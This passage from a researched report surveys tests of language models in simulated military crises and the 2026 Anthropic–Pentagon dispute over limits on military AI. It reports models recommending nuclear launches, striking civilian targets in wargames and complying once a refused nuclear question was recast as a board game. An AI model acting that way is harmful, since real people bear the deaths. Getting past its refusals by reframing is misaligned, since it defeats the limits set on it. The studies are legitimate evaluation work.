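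The two wars show a weakness in GPT-5.2's judgement, because a player that stops one step short of catastrophe will sometimes end up in one anyway when accidents can happen. They aren't evidence that GPT-5.2 had the goal of destroying cities, and it had described one of its choices as "strictly limited to military targets".

### The same model in gentler and harsher tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without a score or an opponent. Two international-relations specialists wrote 151 short situations, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. A model acted as an adviser to a real country and had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording to make 9,514 prompts, then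 gave each prompt to eight models five times, with the options in random order.

Each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of its answers on escalation. Two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, had the lowest and highest rates respectively. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

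In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a board game about a resource called oranium. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected the adviser to "WIN", and a launch would eliminate the other country and win the game at once, with no retaliation. Nothing in the prompt referred to civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 of its English runs, including the 30 in which Alpha was already far ahead and would have won without a launch.

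GPT-5.2 took part in all three tests, so its results are a rough measure of how much the set-up matters.

| Test | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country, with nothing to win | Under 2 per cent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Beat a rival, with time to recover | 1 game in 6 |
| Payne, deadline | Beat a rival before a fixed turn | 8 games in 8 |
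| Touchent, in English | Win a board game that a launch always wins | 90 runs in 90 |

The units differ, because a game contains many decisions, and the figures from Payne's games may include threats and accidents. But a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in only about a fifth of 11-turn games, the average length of the games with deadlines. The rest of the difference must come mostly from what the prompts asked for and what the rules rewarded, so no single figure can be taken as GPT-5.2's attitude to nuclear war.

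#### Which country is asking

In Jensen and colleagues' test, changing only the country in the prompt made a large difference. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States.

Some of this may be sensible. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use in its doctrine because India's conventional forces are stronger, and a quarter of the answers for China in a small follow-up mentioned China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But a model may be repeating what people write about North Korea. In either case, the model's advice reflects what it has learned about the client as well as any values it has. If Pakistan and India both consulted the same model in a crisis, it would probably suggest making nuclear threats more often when advising Pakistan than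 when advising India.

Adding sentences to the escalation questions had a much smaller effect than Touchent's prompt. The researchers compared each question without added text to versions that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option. The version with a strategic strike significantly increased nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The effect may have been smaller because the added sentences described danger but didn't give the model a contest to win.

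#### Asking the same question again

Each model answered each escalation prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On about a quarter of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a certain question. A staff that asks once probably won't see that answer, while a staff that asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Neither would learn much about the model from its own experience. An officer who doesn't like the first answer could also keep asking until the model gives one they prefer, and then truthfully report that the AI recommended it.

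A model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation. It recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of answers, more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

Restraint in a crisis didn't carry over to other subjects either. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GLM declined most often, 72 per cent of the time. These refusals may partly reflect the answer options, which were only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions.

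### Choosing civilian targets

Drinkall's simulation, with its six fictional nations, concerned the law of war rather than nuclear weapons. Each of three models ran it 30 times. Gemini-2.5 struck at least one civilian target in a sixth of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in two-thirds. The list of possible actions clearly identified these targets as civilian. For example, it described a strike on a refugee camp as causing "extensive civilian harm". The system prompt also included an instruction to treat decisions as having real consequences for human lives.

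Half of the 30 possible actions were strikes, and five of those were on civilian targets. Drinkall accepts that this mix may have encouraged violence. But if the six nations had picked all their actions at random, they would have struck civilian targets about 42 times per run. LLaMA-3.1, which struck them most often of the three models, averaged fewer than four. So something in all three models strongly discouraged these strikes but didn't prevent them, whereas the law prohibits them completely. The models showed much less restraint with targets that have both military and civilian uses, such as power stations and ports, which each model struck about 15 to 17 times per run.

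Strikes on civilian targets became more common as the war went on. On a typical day in the first four days, 2.5 per cent of the simulations included one, compared with 25 per cent in the last five days, and 47 per cent for LLaMA-3.1. This is plausibly because each day's prompt included the history so far, and models tended to continue a long record of strikes. The same model also controlled all six nations, so an aggressive model faced five equally aggressive opponents, and LLaMA-3.1 might have behaved better among calmer ones.

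A planning tool that works on one campaign for weeks would build up this kind of history. Testers could miss the problem entirely if they gave it separate questions, each without that history.

### Deciding whether to start a war

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested what makes a model more likely to favour invasion. He used five stories modelled on wars such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Each story included seven facts, each with two possible values, such as high or low public support, which gave 128 combinations per story and 640 in total. GPT-4o mini rated each combination 100 times on a scale from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

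The average answer was 35. High public support at home raised it by about 26 points, and good odds of victory raised it by about 23. Each harmful consequence of war lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, and civilian deaths in the invaded country lowered it least.

The experiment can't quite show that the model values public support more than lives, because the sizes of the effects depend on the ranges Chupilkin picked and aren't weights in a formula inside the model. Public support was either 25 or 65 per cent. Civilian deaths in the first month were either at most 5,000 or at least 10,000, so even the "low" figure could mean thousands of dead. If the choice had been between no deaths and 100,000, the effect of deaths would probably have been larger.

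The comparison between the stories may be more troubling. The model's answers averaged 35.5 for an air campaign to protect civilians from a massacre and 32.7 for an invasion to stop a neighbour leaving the country's sphere of influence, a difference of less than three points. International law treats the two very differently, since the invasion is plain aggression, while the legality of the air campaign is still disputed. A minister who consulted the model about a war of conquest would have learned more about the war's chances of success than about its illegality.

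Other models also gave most weight to support and victory, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet unexpectedly became less willing to invade when victory was likely. Average willingness to invade varied widely, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 39 and GPT-4o at only 2. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differed even though the same company makes both, so a model's maker is a poor guide to what it will recommend.

### Changing what a model does

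Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They reused Rivera and colleagues' 2024 crisis game with one small model, Mistral-7B, which had little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each version of the game ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
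|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Ask the model to plan how to reduce risk while pursuing its aims | 4.61 | 28 per cent |
| Make its word choices less random | 3.33 | 48 per cent |
| Ask it to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57 per cent |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked far better than adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation, which gave a reduction of about 8 per cent. The request also eliminated nuclear actions, but the countries still became more hostile over the 14 days. The score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the request.

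Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but ten runs per version with one weak model are limited evidence for that. The game also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A more basic problem is that if one sentence can make a model this much less aggressive, another could probably make it more aggressive. The result is useful to a careful staff officer, but it does little to restrain a reckless one, who may not want a less aggressive model.

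#### Asking in Japanese

Touchent found that several models were much less likely to launch when the same prompt was in Japanese instead of English. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs that ended in a launch, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Alpha level | Alpha far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
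| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

A further experiment with Sonnet, in the case where Alpha was far ahead, varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when instructed to reason in English and 37 per cent of the time when instructed to reason in Japanese. Changing only the language of the prompt had a much smaller effect.

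Touchent suggests that Japanese has a rich vocabulary for the human consequences of the atomic bombings, and that models draw on it when they reason in Japanese. Sonnet's Japanese answers did often mention moral costs and millions of lives, which the prompt had left out, but they never named Hiroshima. The history of the bomb can't be the whole explanation, because French also cut Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was far ahead. For Gemini Pro, however, French raised launches from 53 to 100 per cent. Claude also translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may have affected the results, but they can't explain the experiment in which the English prompt stayed the same.

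In English runs where Alpha was far ahead, Sonnet launched 40 per cent of the time when it had no instruction about language and 93 per cent of the time when it was told to reason in English. The instruction added no information about the war, the stakes or the objective, so a military buyer would have no reason to expect it to matter and would probably not test it.

### Values, roles and chance

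A sceptic can say that these tests measure role-playing, because the models were told they were leaders or advisers in a contest and played the part. Touchent framed the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Their refusal looks like a value, but the models stopped refusing once the decision was called a game.

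The objection is correct about what the tests measure, but it isn't very reassuring. A system prompt in a real headquarters would also assign a role and an aim. Military planners routinely use wargames, and Thunderforge is meant to test plans in automated ones. If a model recommends a launch only because it wins the game, that recommendation could still end up in a plan that a commander takes seriously.

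The sceptic could add, correctly, that a human who launches missiles in a board game isn't a murderer. But people usually know when they have stopped playing, and it's much less clear that a model can distinguish a real crisis from an invented one, since both reach it as text.

Some of the results look like values that hold up against instructions. When Alpha was level with its rival, Claude Opus 4.6 could have guaranteed a win by launching. It never launched in English, and in some of its explanations it accepted a tie to avoid nuclear destruction. In the losing position, however, it launched 90 per cent of the time. Its restraint limited how it would win, but usually failed when the alternative was defeat. GPT-5.2 followed a similar pattern in Payne's deadline games. This is a bad property for a military system, because armies most need a constraint to hold when they are losing.

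Other limits that seem firm in one test fail in another. Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games and Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues, but Sonnet 4.6 wiped out a defenceless country in 97 per cent of its English runs when it was losing Touchent's game. These are three versions of the model in three different tests, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the model. Researchers could test how far a model's values depend on its instructions by running the same crisis repeatedly and changing only the objective, such as winning, preventing a war or obeying the law.

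There is also little to compare the models with, because none of the 2025 and 2026 tests put the same questions to human officers. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Those models are long out of date. An army deciding whether to use a newer one needs to know whether it's worse than the staff it would assist, but nobody has measured how often the staff would suggest nuclear threats.

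#### Old models and new ones

| Test | Models |
|---|---|
| Payne | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Jensen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B |
| Touchent | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 3 and Pro 3.1, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5, LLaMA-3.1 |
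| Chupilkin | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 |

By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had released successors to all their models in this table. The other models date from 2025 or earlier.

It's hard to say how much of this carries over to their successors. Payne sees strong similarities with an earlier study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which an older generation of Google's models was ruthless and OpenAI's were excessively cooperative, which suggests that some tendencies last. But the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini suggests that other tendencies can differ even between models the same company released in the same year.

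The Pentagon wants its forces to have new commercial models within 30 days of release. Touchent ran the experiments on 1 March 2026 and published them in August, so research at that pace will usually describe models that the forces have already replaced. But Jensen and colleagues have released their questions, and a computer can run all of them on a new model well within a month. The Pentagon could do this for every update, using its own system prompt and deadlines.

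## Who may set the values: governments, suppliers and international agreements

An army can test how a model behaves, but somebody has to decide which behaviour is acceptable. Suppose a defence ministry wants a language model to direct drones that attack vehicles without anyone approving each target. The minister, the commander who would use the drones, the company that trained the model, the legislature and the countries where the drones would fly could all claim a say.

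### Five claims

A government's claim to set the values rests on elections, because voters can remove a government whose wars they dislike but can't remove a company's chief executive. The claim is weaker where voters don't know what limits a targeting system has, and they seldom do, because governments keep most of those limits secret. It is also weakened because the lawyers who tell a government whether it is obeying the law are its own employees.

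Commanders know the situation on the ground, and a court can try them for unlawful attacks. These are good reasons to let them set limits for a particular mission, such as a lower casualty threshold in a crowded town. The case for letting them choose a model's general values is weaker, because they can't see how training shaped the model and their careers depend on winning.

A company usually knows more than its customers about where its model fails. Its staff may also refuse to build something they think is wrong, as people in most other jobs may. But nobody elected them, they have money at stake, and their refusal protects people only if other suppliers refuse too. If three of four suppliers agree to provide a model for the drones, the ministry will buy from one of the three. The people under the drones may even be worse off if the company that refused made the most reliable model.

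A legislature can debate rules in public and bind the ministry and every supplier at once, which probably gives it the best claim to set general limits. But legislatures are slow, and they depend on the ministry for much of what they know about secret systems.

Foreigners face most of the danger from a country's weapons and have no vote there, so other states have a claim to help set the values of its military AI on their behalf. But some of those states are rivals that would gain from limits on everyone else and might ignore the limits themselves.

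### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether the company or the government may set limits on the military's use of Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth's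 AI strategy made "any lawful use" a standard term for all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

There is a good practical argument for the term. Without it, an officer would have to interpret a company's usage policy during an operation, on top of applying the law of war and the rules of engagement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts can be true. Exceptions make a ban more flexible, but a company that grants them by phone gets a say in particular operations.

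Michael also worried about a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the raid of 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The record doesn't show whether the executive had ethical doubts or only doubted that Claude could do the job.

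Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

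### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei objected that today's best AI models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that without proper oversight such weapons can't be relied on to show the judgement of professional soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He did not argue that the weapons are wrong in themselves, and wrote that they may prove critical for national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

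A better model could remove Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons. His objection to mass domestic surveillance is more permanent, because he considers such surveillance incompatible with democratic values however well the software works. This difference affects the company's claim to a say, because Anthropic has special knowledge of how often Claude makes mistakes but not of what democracy requires. Any citizen may still hold a view on what democracy requires and act on it.

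The tests of language models in simulated crises give some support to the worry about reliability, since small changes in wording produced very different decisions, but the models did not control real weapons. The Pentagon can also reply that it has its own weapons testers, and that a country under attack may reasonably prefer an unreliable weapon to none. That reply is less convincing because the Pentagon's strategy lists testing among the possible "blockers".

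### The designation

Shortly before the deadline on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He wrote that the American people and their commander-in-chief, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. The war with Iran began the next day. Claude stayed in use because the orders allowed up to six months to replace it.

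Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
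| Law | A procurement law for national security systems, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Reason for the Pentagon's action, as the court saw it | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
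| Anthropic's control over Claude | It can't alter or shut down a model already in use | It shapes each new version through training |

#### The ruling in California

The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and punished it without a prior hearing. It also held that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's reasons came from one four-page memorandum, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic answered with evidence that it has no access to models the Pentagon has deployed and can't see what the Pentagon asks them. The government didn't rebut this evidence, and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

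The remaining claim was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic, but the judge thought the government's own conduct contradicted this. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which would make little sense if he believed Claude was sabotaged. By April, officials were discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in other sensitive work.

Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still stop buying from Anthropic. Only the wider penalties were unlawful, such as the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company.

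#### The government's case on appeal

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) states the government's position well. Thayer, who also filed a brief on the government's side in the appeals case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues that an army can't plan properly if the supplier of a system it depends on reserves control over the system's lawful uses.

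The appeals court was sympathetic to this from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

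Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises their opinion, which runs roughly like this:

1. The 2018 law covers the risk that anyone may manipulate a product so that it stops doing what the government needs.
2. The law doesn't require a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
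3. Anthropic can't reach into a deployed model, but it decides how the next one will behave, and the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever.
4. Hegseth was therefore entitled to make a clean break, and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude.
5. He excluded Anthropic because it refused a term he considered essential, so he did not punish it for its opinions.

The third step has some merit, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks can't be overruled as easily as a contract, and an army might discover the refusal at a bad moment. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before they approve it, so Anthropic couldn't replace a model without their knowledge. Those tests might miss a rare refusal, but they might miss one in any other company's model too. The argument therefore gives no reason to exclude only Anthropic, unless the company's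 refusal of the contract term shows that it is more likely to interfere.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

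#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. In late November the request was still pending and the ruling stood.

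Both courts would let the Pentagon refuse to buy from companies that reject its terms, but they disagree about what else it may do to those companies. This affects how much the company's claim matters in practice, because Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts. Few suppliers would keep to a principle if they could lose that much, and a smaller one might not survive the loss.

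### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The agreement permits use for "all lawful purposes", a term that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless says that its technology will not direct autonomous weapons, and relies on the contract and technical safeguards to ensure this.

Under the main clause on weapons, OpenAI's model won't "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. What the clause forbids depends on those rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every target. If senior officials followed the directive and approved a drone that chose its own targets, the clause might not stop the model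 from directing it.

#### Whether a contract can freeze the law

OpenAI says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so its limits would still apply if the government loosened those laws and policies. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording doesn't do this. A promise to act lawfully normally means obeying the law in force at the time of the act. Contracts that fix the law at the date of signing use a "freezing clause", and OpenAI has published none. The contract cites the 2023 directive by its date, but in a sentence about testing, which Howard and Versweyveld read as a description of current policy and not a promise. They also quote Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, who says that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants.

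They also cite Supreme Court cases to show that a contract can't restrain future legislation. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the railway no longer had to honour them.

These cases seem less relevant than the argument about wording. The Mottleys lost because the new law prohibited what the railway had promised. If the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control, keeping a person in charge would still be legal, so the old promise and the new policy wouldn't conflict. Anthropic's earlier terms show that the Pentagon can agree to limits stricter than the law. OpenAI could have asked for a clause that forbids its models from selecting and attacking targets without human approval, even if law or policy later allowed it. A court might not force a government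 to keep such a promise during a war, but OpenAI would have a clear reason to end the contract.

#### Safeguards that OpenAI controls

The technical safeguards may be more effective than the clause. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as drones, and it argues that fully autonomous weapons would need models installed on such devices.

That is probably true of a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. But a drone with a working link could fly using simple onboard software while a model in a distant data centre chose its targets. The cloud restriction wouldn't prevent this, so protection would depend on whether OpenAI's safety software or its security-cleared engineers recognised what the model was doing.

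These safeguards also give OpenAI more practical power over military operations than Anthropic had. Anthropic's limits were only written promises. The safety monitor in its government models could record risk scores but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. OpenAI's software could in principle block an answer during an operation. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier might interfere with its systems, it accepted an arrangement with more of that risk. It may trust OpenAI more because OpenAI agreed to the general rule. Still, this suggests that the Pentagon cared at least as much about who has the formal right to decide as about who could switch the software off.

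If the Pentagon relaxed its policy and ordered a use that OpenAI's software blocked, OpenAI would have to remove the block or refuse a lawful use. It would then be in much the same position as Anthropic in February. OpenAI seems to have seen this as a danger for the whole industry, since it told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a risk and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company.

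### The Pentagon's principles in practice

The Pentagon has had its own ethical principles for AI since February 2020. They require its use of AI to be:

- responsible: people exercise appropriate judgement and remain answerable for the system;
- equitable: the department takes steps to minimise unintended bias;
- traceable: staff understand how the system was developed and can audit it;
- reliable: the system has defined uses and the department tests it for them;
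- governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

A 2021 memorandum set out six "tenets" for putting these into practice, and a 2022 plan added 64 tasks. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, examines how far they were carried out. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the findings. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials blamed other priorities. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts and was unlikely to fill the rest.

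GAO also surveyed ten military organisations about one AI project each. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Monitoring makes a system governable in practice, because an off switch helps only if somebody notices that the system is misbehaving. Air Force officials said suppliers didn't reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their commercial models, which makes it hard to keep those models traceable.

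Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Ten projects can't represent the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February, and because the survey asked about the tenets, it is only indirect evidence on the 2020 principles. The staffing figures are more worrying because they concern the whole department, where three people can't do much to check hundreds of projects.

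The principles have also lost some of their authority. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo rather than a formal department instruction. The January 2026 strategy then gave "Responsible AI" a new meaning, which GAO describes as using models free from usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". The term once referred to the department's limits on itself, but now also covers freedom from suppliers' limits. The two meanings are compatible, since a department could reject suppliers' rules and still follow its own strictly, though it would need enough staff to do so.

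The U.S. Congress could make the principles binding. Proposals before it include the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026. One Senate bill defines the principles as those in effect on 1 January 2025, so the department couldn't change what the law refers to by rewriting them. OpenAI's contract seems to lack a dated reference of this kind. A later Congress could repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public.

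### Agreements between states

Foreign governments have much less influence over these choices than American courts and companies do. The most important recent agreement is the understanding between Trump and Xi that Bessent announced on 20 November 2026. Reuters reported that Bessent counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. The understanding covers any major military operation, so it goes further than the November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

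The understanding is still very loose. Neither government has defined "major" or "involvement". The Iran war would satisfy it, because people decided to start the war and approved the targets. A president who approved a campaign of autonomous drone attacks once, on the first morning, might satisfy it too. The understanding is more useful as a safeguard against a war that begins when two automated systems react to each other, since a person on each side would have a chance to stop it, but it doesn't cover Russia.

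The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have aimed at more detailed rules. Since 2023 a group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its deadline is the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its drafts would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war and would require human judgement and control suited to the circumstances. These rules would leave room for a naval gun that shoots down missiles but would restrict a drone that searches for and attacks people in a city.

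The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In late 2025 more than 150 states supported a General Assembly resolution that called for the group to complete its work, but the United States and Russia voted against it. A text that needs both countries' consent is unlikely to forbid the weapons they most want. Other states could write a treaty without them, as happened with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it made landmines much less acceptable and many other countries destroyed their stocks. Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban, because an army can secretly make a weapon autonomous with a software update.

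### What the texts fix

| Text | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" term | A supplier may not forbid a lawful use | Which lawful uses the government should choose |
| Anthropic's terms | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | How much civilian harm to accept when people approve the strikes |
| OpenAI's agreement | Human control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires it | When policy should require it |
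| The 2020 principles | Systems should be answerable, tested and possible to switch off | What the systems are for |
| Trump–Xi understanding | A person takes part before a major operation begins | What that person should weigh, and who approves each strike |

All five are constraints or procedures, and none specifies an objective for a system. A planning system could satisfy all of them while ranking strikes by military importance alone and giving civilian deaths no weight, as long as the officers who approved the strikes kept within the law. The same texts would also permit a system that put civilian lives first.

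A military AI system's objective comes from whoever writes the strategy, the scoring rule or the system prompt. In the Pentagon's strategy, that objective is dominance, and the people who turn it into instructions for each system are mostly officials and contractors whose work the public never sees. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued for months over two forbidden uses, but hardly at all over what Claude should recommend in the many uses both allowed.
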